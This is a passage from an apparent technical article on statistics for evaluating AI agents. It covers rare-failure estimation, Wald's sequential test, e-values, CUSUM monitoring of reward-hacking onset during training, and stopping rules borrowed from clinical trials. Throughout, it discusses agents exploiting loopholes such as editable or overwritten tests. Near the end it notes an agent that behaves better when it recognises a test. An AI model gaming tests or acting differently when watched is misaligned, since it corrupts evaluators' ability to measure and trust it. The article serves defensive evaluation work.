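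Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that this forecast typically predicts too many failures, which is the safer direction. It predicts too few when the test set lacks a rare kind of input on which the model fails often. Reward hacking fits that description well, since exploits are concentrated in tasks with a loophole. If 0.1% of tasks have a loophole that the agent always uses, 37% of test sets with 1,000 tasks contain no such task. A forecast from such a set extends the trend of ordinary tasks, so it doesn't account for the roughly 100 loophole tasks expected among 100,000 real ones.

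### Amplifying failures that training has made rare

Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they usually keep earlier versions of a model in which the failure was more common. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri measured harmful behaviour in mixtures of Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant, then extrapolated the trend back to the original model.

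Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one labelled batch. ALE compares the token probabilities before and after safety training and exaggerates the difference in reverse until failures are common. A scan without labels finds a strength α* at which the failure rate still responds steadily to changes in strength. The researchers then label about 1,000 responses at that strength and calculate

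P̂(β) = P̂* · exp[(β − α*)·ŝ],

where P̂* is the failure rate in the batch, β is the strength that corresponds to the actual model, and ŝ is the slope of the log failure rate. The slope comes from the failures themselves, as the average change in their log-probability per unit of strength.

They tested ALE by estimating 41 failure rates for Qwen3-8B on code-writing tasks. In one task, the model should compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality check. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of the 41 cases, at rates down to about 0.001%. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of labelled responses. With ALE, the researchers labelled about 21,500 responses but generated about 69,000, including the unlabelled scans, so the method reduces labelling more than generation.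 This matters for agents, because running an episode can cost more than labelling it.

ALE did worse on longer functions, where the model could fail in several ways. One estimate was too low by a factor of eight and another was too high by a factor of five. Importance sampling from the same batch did even worse when the amplified model failed differently from the real one. In one task, none of the failing programs found by direct measurement appeared in the amplified batch. The importance sampling estimate for that task was 1.3% of the measured rate, while ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high.

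*Iterative Unalignment* goes further and trains the altered model specifically for sampling. In Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the training rewards progress towards the rare event and penalises departures from the original model, with a penalty that grows when the weights become too uneven. They split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

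Var(p̂) = (p²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is how often the altered model produces the event and χ² measures how unevenly it amplifies the different ways of producing it. Pushing r up carelessly usually raises χ² as well.

The researchers tested this on events whose true probability they could check, such as a certain word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling, including training time.

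At the rates that matter in most agent evaluations, the method is less efficient than plain sampling. For three words in a fixed order, it used more than twice the resources of plain sampling at a probability of 0.01%, and about 59 times the resources at 0.26%. Training on single words alone used 38,400 sampled texts, while plain sampling at a rate of 0.1% reaches a 50% error with 4,000. The penalty also can't restore failure modes that the training signal doesn't capture.

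### What an outside evaluator can use

Many outside evaluators see only the agent's responses and actions, not its weights or token probabilities. They can still use importance sampling on the tasks, because they choose the tasks. Suppose 5% of real tasks have editable tests, and the agent exploits 2% of these and nothing else, for an overall rate of 0.1%. Testing only such tasks and multiplying the result by 0.05 takes 196 episodes for a 50% relative error, instead of the 4,000 needed when sampling from all tasks. But if the agent also exploited 0.1% of the other tasks, the overall rate would be almost twice as high, and the estimate would still be about 0.1%. The evaluator should therefore run some episodes on ordinary tasks, and has to know how common each kind of task is in real use.

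Splitting is also possible if the evaluator runs the environment and can save its state. Restoring the conversation is harder, because the provider may hide the agent's reasoning and offer no way to restore it. A restarted agent would then be in a different state from the one that reached the milestone.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that applies splitting to prompts and needs only the model's responses. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and makes small changes to them, discarding any change that brings the response's severity below the current threshold. Each round reaches behaviour about ten times rarer than the last. In four comparisons, RareTrap's average estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

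The researchers used RareTrap to estimate how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to a prompt. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 calls. Plain sampling would have found about 25 such responses in that many calls, so there was little to gain from RareTrap. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.03%, from 3,700 calls. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in that many calls. If the changed prompts gave independent results, RareTrap's relative error would be about 17%, compared with 90% for plain sampling. The prompts are related, so the real gain is smaller.

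These rates apply to strings of roughly 40 tokens that RareTrap generates from another model's vocabulary. Changing that model shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say that the rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, which a yes-or-no exploit label does not provide.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Possible with responses alone? |
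|---|---|---|
| Oversampling risky tasks | Share of each kind of task in real use | Yes |
| Milestone splitting | Environment and conversation that can restart from a saved state | Often |
| Tail extrapolation | Many episodes on each task | Yes, at high cost |
| RareTrap | Graded severity score and a defined set of prompts | Yes |
| Weighted ensemble | Partial responses, and internal activations for the best results | Only in its weaker form |
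| Reasoning prefixes | Token probabilities and control over the start of the reasoning | No |
| ALE | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | No |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights | No |

For exploit rates between about 0.1% and 1%, oversampling risky tasks is the best choice for an outside evaluator because it is simple, works on whole agent episodes and needs nothing from the developer. Splitting is worth the extra work when the exploit has a clear sequence of steps. At rates far below 0.01%, the methods that have greatly reduced the number of samples needed require token probabilities or weights, and they were tested on short outputs. An evaluator without that access should report a zero-failure bound at these rates instead of an estimate.

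## Tests that may stop after any episode

An ordinary test assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of episodes in advance and analyses the results once. But results arrive one at a time and every episode costs money, so evaluators may want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often researchers would find a difference between two equally good treatments if they repeated a 5% test as data accumulated and stopped at the first significant result. The rate is 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten, and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

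Five separate experiments would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. Repeatedly checking one experiment inflates the false positive rate less, but still enough to mislead. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains that the inflation is smaller because each check reuses the data from earlier ones. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) simulated comparisons of two equally good systems, stopping whenever an ordinary 95% interval lay entirely above zero. This rule produced a false positive for the first system in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

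### Wald's test for 1% against 5%

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. Suppose an evaluator will accept an agent with an exploit rate of 1% but not one with a rate of 5%, and wants at most a 5% chance of error in either case. After each episode, the evaluator calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at a rate of 5% than at 1%, and takes the logarithm. An exploit adds

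ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609,

and a clean episode adds

ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041.

Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting an agent whose true rate is 1%, and β the tolerated chance of accepting one whose true rate is 5%. The evaluator rejects the agent when the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and accepts it when the sum falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). If α and β are both 0.05, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.944.

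A sequence of episodes reaches the rejection boundary only if it is at least 19 times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 1%. So if a 5% agent reaches that boundary 95% of the time, a 1% agent can reach it at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the acceptance boundary, with the two rates exchanged.

The whole test fits in a small table that the evaluator can prepare in advance:

| Exploits so far | Reject the low rate if the latest exploit came by episode | Accept the low rate at episode |
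|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

Each further exploit moves both limits by 40 episodes, because one exploit cancels out about 39 clean episodes.

Wald's approximation for the average length divides the expected final sum by the expected change per episode. At a rate of 1%, the sum falls by an average of 0.0247 per episode and ends near −2.65 (95% of runs at −2.944 and 5% at +2.944), which gives 107 episodes. At 5%, it rises by an average of 0.0413 per episode, which gives 64 episodes. The approximation assumes that the sum stops exactly on a boundary, but an exploit usually carries it well past the upper one. An exact calculation gives averages of about 112 episodes at 1% and 79 at 5%. Overshooting the boundary also means that the test rejects a 1% agent about 3% of the time instead of 5%.

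A fixed design with the same error limits takes 181 episodes and rejects the 1% exploit rate if five or more contain an exploit. Wald's test needs about 40% fewer episodes on average when the agent's exploit rate is 1%, and less than half as many when it is 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer episodes on average at either exploit rate.

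The guarantees cover agents with exploit rates of at most 1% or at least 5%. Between those rates, the test still reaches a decision, but no guarantee applies to it. At a rate of about 2.5%, exploits and clean episodes balance out, so the sum drifts in neither direction. The test then accepts about 55% of the time and takes about 160 episodes on average. Some runs last far longer, because the sum can stay between the boundaries indefinitely if an agent exploits once every 40 episodes. Evaluators should therefore set a maximum number of episodes and report no decision if the test reaches it. This limit cannot increase either error rate.

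Acceptance after 72 clean episodes rules out only failure rates near 5% and above and does not show that the rate is 1%, because the zero-failure bound for 72 episodes is 4.1%.

### The same test as a bet

Like the method of Li and colleagues, Wald's ratio can be read as a gambler's money, here bet against the claim that the exploit rate is 1% or less. The gambler starts with one unit. Each exploit multiplies the money by 5, and each clean episode multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

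0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. Only a rate above 1% makes the game favourable.

*Ville's inequality* states that a gambler who starts with one unit, never goes into debt, and plays a fair or losing game has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units. The average final amount cannot exceed the starting amount of 1 under any quitting rule, so the gambler can reach 20 at most one time in 20. An evaluator can therefore check after every episode and reject the claim as soon as the money reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

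An *e-process* is any record of a bettor's money in such a game. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and averages at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim under test is true. An *e-value* is a single amount with the same property; *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the claim is true. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that, for two fixed rates, the betting test is Wald's test without the lower boundary. The two tests reject the low rate after almost the same results. For example, the betting test rejects it if two exploits occur within seven episodes, compared with eight for Wald's test. To accept an agent, the evaluator runs a second bet against the claim that the rate is 5% or more. That bet reaches 20 units after 73 clean episodes.

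E-values are also easy to combine by multiplication. Suppose one laboratory stops with 5 units because its budget ran out. Another finds the result interesting and starts a new bet on fresh episodes, which ends with 4 units. The product, 20, is enough to reject the claim. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that products of e-values stay valid when the data determine the stopping point, and that p-values cannot be multiplied in this way.

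The difficulty is choosing the size of the bet. For any average rate m, the gambler can multiply the money by

1 + λ(X − m)

after each episode, where X is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. The bet above has m = 0.01 and λ = 4.04, which is the best choice if the true rate is 5%. If the true rate is 2%, the claim of 1% is false, but this bet still loses about 0.8% per episode in the long run because it is too large. The gambler can adjust λ as results come in, provided each bet depends only on earlier episodes. Another solution is to divide the starting money among bets of many sizes.

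### Confidence sequences and their price

Li and colleagues' confidence sequence consists of upper limits, but other confidence sequences give a two-sided interval after every episode. With 95% probability, all these intervals contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop whenever the latest one is narrow enough.

To build such a sequence, the evaluator bets against every possible rate m at once and keeps the rates against which the bet has not reached 20 units. Suppose that for each m, the gambler divides the money evenly among bets tuned to every rate between 0 and 1. After k exploits in n episodes, the average over all these bets simplifies to

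1/[(n + 1) · C(n,k) · mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The denominator is n + 1 times the binomial probability of the observed count. A rate m therefore stays in the interval as long as that probability is above 0.05/(n + 1). The same formula works for success rates:

| Result | Exact interval for one planned check | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% | 37% to 92% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% | 54% to 83% |
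| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 65% to 75% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 7.3% |

At 100 episodes with 70 successes, the confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as the exact interval, and it would need about 270 episodes to match the exact interval's width at 100. The difference is larger for rare events, because most of the stake is bet on high exploit rates. Concentrating the bets on low rates works better for these events.

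In one special case, checking after every episode doesn't increase the number of episodes needed. If a gambler testing rate m bets everything on an exploit rate of zero, each clean episode multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − m). The money reaches 20 units exactly when the zero-failure bound falls to m. So 299 clean episodes from the start rule out a rate of 1%, however often the evaluator checked. But the first exploit leaves the gambler with nothing. The method of Li and colleagues can continue after a failure, so it needs more clean episodes.

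Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, argue that e-processes lose too much power. In their main example, a fixed test with 500 observations detected a small effect 90% of the time, while a test based on an e-process did so only 44% of the time within 510 observations. They add that such tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the fixed test. The 44% depends on the bet used, however. A bet tuned to exactly that effect would reach 20 units within 510 observations about 80% of the time, so much of the loss comes from not knowing the effect's size in advance.

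Their alternative keeps the fixed test and predicts its outcome. After each observation, they calculate the probability that the planned test will reject the null hypothesis if the null holds for all remaining observations, and they stop once that probability passes a threshold. This method had 91% power with the maximum raised slightly to 510 observations. With the original maximum, it stopped after 384 observations on average. It requires a planned maximum, which an evaluator with a fixed budget already has.

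An even simpler option is to stop the fixed design for exploit rates early. Since five exploits in 181 episodes mean rejection, the evaluator can stop at the fifth exploit without changing either error rate. For an agent with a 5% exploit rate, the test then ends after just under 100 episodes on average. An e-process is worth its drawbacks when the evaluator doesn't know how long the evaluation will run, or when others may add to it later.

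### What the savings on language models are measured against

Several recent studies apply these methods to language models and report large savings, though their size depends on the alternative used for comparison. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used records of 206 vision-language models on 31 benchmarks. Stopping when the 95% interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points took 80% less evaluation than running everything. A random fifth of the data, chosen in advance, would have given about the same precision, so most of the saving comes from benchmarks that were larger than necessary. The sequential method's advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand how much data is enough. It uses checks scheduled in advance, as clinical trials do, and assumes independent observations.

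Agent benchmarks rarely have extra data. At a success rate of 70%, an interval of ±2.5 points requires about 1,300 independent tasks even with a single planned check, so a benchmark of 100 tasks would never meet this stopping rule.

*CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of answers that need labels. A small language model first estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong. The method then selects the most informative answers for labeling more often and corrects for the unequal selection. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it needed a median of 3,242 labels to narrow a 95% confidence sequence to a total width of 5 points, compared with 8,144 for a standard betting method with random selection. Across three benchmarks, it used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard method. A version without the small model, which only accounted better for the labels already collected from the finite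 pool, used 37% to 46% fewer.

These savings are relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. A simple random sample of fixed size needs at most 1,537 labels for an interval of the same width, about half the number CELEUS needed on MMLU. CELEUS also requires the tested model's answers to every question before labelling starts. That makes sense when labels are the main expense, but for agents the main expense is usually running the episodes, which CELEUS does not reduce.

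In the study's simulations, an earlier method used the same data to group the questions and to calculate the interval. At its stopping point, the interval excluded the true value 16.1% of the time, although the method's stated error rate was 5%. The interval from CELEUS excluded it 2.1% of the time.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) choose which questions to run, which is closer to what an agent evaluator needs. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, then select the questions that should narrow the confidence sequence fastest. In experiments with synthetic data, no selection rule was best everywhere, and plain random selection was often competitive, so evaluators can start with random selection and lose little. A question that the rule seldom selects must get a large weight when it comes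 up, so the gambler has to keep the bets small to avoid losing everything on it, and this slows down the whole test.

What an evaluation estimates can matter more than which questions it uses. Hait simulated a comparison of two systems on four groups of tasks, where the true overall difference was 7.3 points. Keeping a separate confidence sequence for each group and combining the four took a median of about 4,520 paired evaluations to identify the better system. Pooling the results into one sequence took a median of 965 when the groups appeared in their target proportions, and 765 when the noisier groups appeared more often. The pooled simulations checked the results more often, but checking only every 100 evaluations raised the medians only to 1,005 and 805.

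Splitting the episodes into J equal groups gives each group 1/J of the episodes, so each group's interval is √J times as wide as the interval from pooling them all. Averaging the J intervals does not narrow the result, and requiring all of them to be correct at once widens them further. With four groups, the combined interval is at least twice as wide as the pooled one. An evaluator who needs only an overall exploit rate should pool the episodes and keep separate sequences only for groups that need their own guarantee.

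In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) used Wald's sequential test to check whether an agent had become worse after an update. He estimates that a fixed design needs about 100 episodes per scenario to detect a drop of 10 points. Across three scenarios, including customer support and code generation, the sequential test needed 78% fewer episodes.

This figure depends on which agents are tested. In the example of 1% against 5%, an agent that never exploits finishes after 72 episodes instead of 181, which is 60% fewer. An agent that exploits in half its episodes finishes after about four, or 98% fewer, while one that exploits in 2.5% of them needs only about 12% fewer. An evaluator should plan for the number of episodes that hard cases like this last one require.

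### Assumptions that agent evaluations break

The guarantees hold only if each episode's expected exploit rate, given everything that happened before it, is no higher than the limit being tested. Agent evaluations can violate this condition in several ways.

Task order can bias a test that may stop early. If a benchmark lists its tasks by source and the first 72 have no loophole, Wald's test accepts every agent before reaching a task on which the agent could cheat. Shuffling the tasks beforehand solves this problem. Running episodes in parallel can bias the order again if exploits take less time than honest work, because counting episodes in the order they finish then puts too many exploits at the start. The evaluator should fix the order before the episodes begin and wait for slow ones. Checking only after each batch is fine, since fewer checks cannot increase the chance of a false alarm.

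*Repeated attempts.* Suppose an agent always exploits a loophole that 1% of tasks contain, and the evaluator runs each task five times before moving to the next. A single task with the loophole produces five exploits in a row, which pushes the sum over the upper boundary, so the agent passes only if none of the first 15 tasks has the loophole. The test therefore rejects the agent 14% of the time, nearly three times the intended limit. If 5% of tasks have the loophole, the test accepts the agent 46% of the time instead of 5%.

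The solution is to place one bet per task instead of one per episode. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read price charts, groups related observations into independent blocks and bets on the average of each block. For an agent, X in the betting formula becomes the share of a task's five attempts that contain an exploit. The bet remains fair because the formula depends only on the average of X. Wald's version doesn't allow this because it assumes separate yes-or-no results.

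The test assumes that the agent doesn't change. Bhardwaj describes a company whose support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday. The provider then updates the underlying model without notice, and by Wednesday the agent gets only 71% right. A similar change could happen during a test. Suppose an agent has completed 60 clean episodes when an update raises its exploit rate to 5%. It needs only 12 more clean episodes to pass, and it has a 54% chance of completing them. Evaluators should pin the model version where the provider allows it, and otherwise restart the test after any known update.

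Wald's test depends on correct labels. The imperfect monitor in the earlier example flagged 2.9% of episodes when the true exploit rate was 1%. If the evaluator counts these flags as exploits, the test rejects this acceptable agent about 60% of the time. A person should therefore confirm each flag before it counts.

### Watching for a rate that rises during training

The agent changes constantly during training, and evaluators want to know when its exploit rate began to rise. An ordinary bet is poorly suited to this because a long clean record would hide the change. In Wald's example without the lower boundary, the sum falls to −41 after 1,000 clean episodes, and it would then take 28 exploits in quick succession to raise it to the level for rejection.

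The *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ).

As before, zₜ is 1.609 for an exploit and −0.041 for a clean episode. The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. After a long clean period, C is at zero, so it starts to rise with the next exploit.

Suppose a laboratory tests every checkpoint of a training run with 20 episodes on new tasks. One exploit in 20 episodes is weak evidence, because an agent with a 1% exploit rate has an 18% chance of producing at least one. On the chart, a checkpoint with one exploit adds 1.609 − 19 × 0.041, or about 0.83. Four such checkpoints in a row bring the total to 3.3, above a threshold of 2.944, although no single one of them would have justified an alarm.

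A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, unlike a confidence sequence, which limits the total chance of one. The evaluator therefore sets the threshold, h, according to how often false alarms are acceptable. With h = 2.944, an agent that stays at 1% sets off a false alarm about once in 1,100 episodes, and a sudden jump to 5% takes about 60 episodes to detect. Raising h to 4.6 reduces false alarms to about one in 7,000 episodes but increases the delay to about 100 episodes. A jump to 50% takes only about four episodes to detect with the lower threshold.

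Monitoring the whole training run is useful because the onset of reward hacking is hard to predict. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the onset, defined as the point when half of the sampled solutions contain a hack, varied widely between repeated runs. The exploit rate before training did not predict it well either, since a model that started with a higher rate sometimes reached the onset later. A chart designed to detect a hack rate of 5% would normally raise an alarm well before the onset, while the laboratory could still stop the run or close the loophole.

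Training provides plenty of samples for such a chart. The runs by Deng and colleagues produced about 257 solutions per step on average, but with 16 to 64 solutions to each problem, a step covered only about 4 to 16 problems. Solutions to the same problem are correlated, so treating all 257 as independent would cause false alarms whenever a batch contained an easily exploited problem. The laboratory could instead use the average for each problem, or test every checkpoint on the same varied set of new tasks.

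They also built a simulator that predicts the onset before training begins. After learning from ten runs of a small model, it predicted the median onset for a larger model with an average error of 11.3% across eight unseen training recipes. A laboratory can use such a forecast to decide when to test more often, but individual runs still differ from the median.

An alarm shows that the rate has probably risen, but it comes some time after the rise began. The last point where the chart was at zero is a better estimate of the start. In the example of four checkpoints, that is just before the first of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends confirming an onset with three kinds of evidence: earlier checkpoints where the exploit is absent or weak, a period in which it rises sharply, and later checkpoints where it still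 earns reward. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that the model learned to exploit the task, but not when.

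## Stopping rules from clinical trials

Wald's test can end after any episode, but researchers running clinical trials rarely check their results that often, because data arrive from many hospitals and must be cleaned and compared before use. In most trials that allow early stopping, researchers therefore analyse the data only a few times, on a schedule, and require stronger evidence at each analysis than they would in a single final test. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the council that harmonises drug rules across countries, calls this a *group sequential design*.

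### Who sees the results

The company or institute behind a trial, its *sponsor*, usually appoints a separate *data monitoring committee* of clinicians and at least one statistician to review the data. The US drug regulator, the FDA, describes the committee's role in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Members should have no financial tie to the sponsor apart from their fee, and no other role in the trial. A written charter sets the meeting dates and planned analyses, ideally before the first patient joins. An independent statistician shows the committee how the treatment groups compare, and the committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, most often to continue as planned. US rules require such a committee only for some emergency trials without patient consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

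The secrecy matters because people who know the interim results behave differently. Doctors who hear of a small early effect may take it as proof that the treatment doesn't work and recruit fewer patients. ICH warns that no later analysis can adjust for such changes. The sponsor's decisions can also reveal the results. If the sponsor uses a formula based on the interim effect to enlarge a trial, anyone who knows the formula can work out the effect from the new size.

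A developer that evaluates its own agent is in the same position as a clinical trial's sponsor. If its engineers see the agent trailing at the first interim look, they may adjust the scaffold or declare some tasks broken, and the remaining episodes then test a different agent or use a different set of tasks. A simple safeguard is to have someone outside the team keep the running totals and tell the team only whether to continue.

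### Five looks at 500 tasks

Suppose an evaluator compares a new agent with an old one on 500 tasks, one episode each, and looks at the results after every 100 tasks. At each look, the evaluator divides the difference between the agents by its standard error. Using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at all five looks would give a false positive 14% of the time.

In 1977, Pocock proposed raising the threshold by the same amount at every look, which for five looks makes it 2.41. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls. At look k of five, it is

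2.04 · √(5/k),

which gives 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. Both designs keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

The thresholds are easier to compare when expressed as leads, meaning how many more tasks one agent has passed than the other. The table uses the earlier paired example, in which the per-task difference between the agents has a variance of 0.26.

| Tasks so far | Pocock's threshold | Lead needed | O'Brien and Fleming's threshold | Lead needed |
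|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.41 | 13 | 4.56 | 24 |
| 200 | 2.41 | 18 | 3.23 | 24 |
| 300 | 2.41 | 22 | 2.63 | 24 |
| 400 | 2.41 | 25 | 2.28 | 24 |
| 500 | 2.41 | 28 | 2.04 | 24 |

O'Brien and Fleming's rule in effect requires the same lead at every look, because the threshold, measured in standard errors, falls exactly as fast as the standard error of the lead grows. A single test after 500 tasks would require a lead of 23, so the four extra looks add almost nothing to the lead required at the end.

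Pocock's rule makes early stopping more likely than O'Brien and Fleming's. If the new agent's true advantage is 6.4 points, which a single test would detect 80% of the time, Pocock's rule ends the comparison at the first look about 12% of the time, and O'Brien and Fleming's about once in 2,000 comparisons. At the final look, however, a lead of 25 would be significant in a single test but not under Pocock's rule. To keep 80% power, Pocock's design needs a maximum of about 23% more tasks than a single test, and O'Brien and Fleming's about 3% more. Pocock's rule therefore suits expensive episodes and agents that may differ greatly, while O'Brien and Fleming's is the better default for agents of similar ability.

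Arviv and colleagues used Pocock's approach for their vision-language benchmarks, mainly as a demonstration. They also tried a rule that stops the evaluation when more data barely narrow the interval. This rule cut the evaluation by 44%, with a loss of 0.13 points of precision.

Early stopping has two side effects that neither boundary corrects. First, it exaggerates the new agent's advantage, because a comparison that ends early does so on an unusually good stretch. In the example, Pocock's rule stops after 100 tasks only if the new agent leads by at least 13 points, twice its true advantage. ICH recommends estimates that adjust for this. Second, early stopping leaves less data on everything else, so regulators often expect a minimum number of patients for judging safety. In an agent evaluation, the zero-failure bound on the exploit rate is about five times as high after 100 clean episodes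 as after 500. The evaluator can declare the capability result and still run the remaining tasks to look for exploits.

### Spending the error rate

Both boundaries assume that the evaluator knows the number of looks and spaces them evenly. In practice a server may fail, or a reviewer may be away. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 by treating the 5% as a budget. An *alpha-spending function* states how much of it the evaluator may have used by the time a share t of the data is in. One such function approximates Pocock's boundary:

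α(t) = 0.05 · ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

With 20% of the tasks done, the spending function allows a false positive rate of 1.5%, which gives a z-score threshold of 2.44. If a delay moves the first look to 30% of the tasks, the allowed rate rises to 2.1% and the threshold falls to 2.31. At each later look, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false positive at that look equals the increase in the allowed rate since the previous look. This calculation uses only the looks made so far, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many will follow.

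The false positive rate is guaranteed to stay within 5% only if the timing of interim looks doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator who adds a look because the lead is one task short of the threshold loses that guarantee.

### Stopping a comparison that will probably fail

A trial can also stop for *futility*, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Suppose that after 300 tasks the new agent leads by only two. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule it needs a lead of 24 after 500 tasks, so it has to gain 22 more on the last 200. If its true advantage is the planned 6.4 points, the chance of this is about 12%. If the current trend continues, it is about 0.3%. An evaluator who decided beforehand to stop if the chance fell below 20% would skip the last 200 tasks.

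Stopping for futility can't produce a false positive, but it sometimes means abandoning an agent that is better. Some designs use the futility rule to justify slightly lower thresholds for success. An evaluator who then ignores the futility rule will exceed the 5% limit on false positives, so it is safer to calculate the success thresholds as if the futility rule didn't exist.

Holmes and Walker apply the same forecasting idea to success. They replayed aspirin data from the International Stroke Trial, covering 19,397 patients. By month 7 of 15, the predicted probability of a significant final result had passed their 95% threshold, even assuming that aspirin would make no difference in the remaining data. Their groups had 9,071 and 10,326 patients, and the trial's even randomisation would almost never produce a gap that large, so the replay is better as an illustration of the stopping rule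 than as evidence about aspirin.

### Two stages for a small budget

Early cancer trials test whether a drug deserves a larger study, often with fewer than 50 patients. Five interim analyses would be too many for so few patients, and in 1989 Richard Simon worked out designs with two stages. These designs suit agent tasks that take days to run. Suppose a laboratory will develop an agent further if it solves 30% of such tasks but not if it solves 10%. The laboratory first runs ten tasks and stops if the agent solves none or one. Otherwise it runs 19 more and continues development if the agent solves at least six of the 29.

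An agent with a true rate of 10% fails at the first stage 74% of the time, so testing it takes 15 tasks on average. The laboratory wrongly continues with it 4.7% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 30% passes the whole test 80.5% of the time. A single-stage design with the same error limits always takes 25 tasks. Simon also published a *minimax* version, which keeps the maximum number of tasks as small as possible. It runs 15 tasks and then ten more, so its maximum equals the single-stage design's 25, and it averages 19.5 tasks with the weaker agent.

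Simon's designs stop early only for failure. An agent that passes eight of the first ten tasks still has to complete the other 19, which gives the laboratory more chances to see an exploit.

### A lower bar for harm

A committee needs compelling evidence to stop a trial for benefit, because the result may change how doctors treat everyone with the disease. The FDA considers weaker evidence sufficient to stop for harm in most cases. For example, at the second of five looks at the data, a committee might require a benefit of 3.23 standard errors but act on a harm of two. Repeated checks for harm also produce false alarms, and a committee that uses a lower threshold accepts more of them. The FDA makes an exception when a drug seems to be working, because the committee then needs a precise estimate of the harm to weigh against the benefit.

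A committee needs a comparison group to interpret some adverse events but not others. Some older patients will have heart attacks during any trial, so the committee can attribute heart attacks to the drug only if the treated group has more of them. A few reactions, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome (in which the skin blisters and peels), are so characteristic of drugs that a single case can establish the cause.

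In an agent evaluation, a capability claim corresponds to the benefit and an exploit to an adverse event. A developer should have to cross a strict boundary before announcing that a new agent is better, while a few confirmed exploits should be enough to pause the evaluation and read transcripts. An overwritten test script is like the skin reaction, because the file is proof of what happened. A large gap between visible and hidden test scores is more like a heart attack. Honest agents produce such gaps too, so the evaluator has to compare the rate with that of another agent or with the rate on a version of the task without the loophole.

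Committees can also change a trial instead of ending it, such as by lowering the dose or excluding the patients most at risk. An evaluator can likewise close a loophole or remove internet access and continue, but the episodes before and after the change then belong to different tests.

### Where agents differ from patients

An agent's episode, unlike a patient's illness, can be rerun from the start. A false alarm therefore usually takes up some hours of reading and computing, which is a reason to set the bar for raising an alarm even lower than in medicine. Being able to rerun episodes also removes most of the ethical pressure to stop early for benefit.

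A clinical trial that finds serious harm stops to protect its participants. An exploit in a sealed test environment normally injures no one. It spoils a score and wastes money, but it may be what the evaluator wants to study. An evaluator who stops at the second exploit learns little about the exploit rate. To estimate that rate, the evaluator should set the number of episodes in advance and complete them all.

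Patients usually don't know which treatment they are getting, and few could fake normal liver test results if they did. An agent, however, may recognise the test and behave better because of it, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. Stopping boundaries don't correct for this because they control only errors due to chance. An agent that behaves well only in tests will cross the boundary for safety as reliably as a safe agent.

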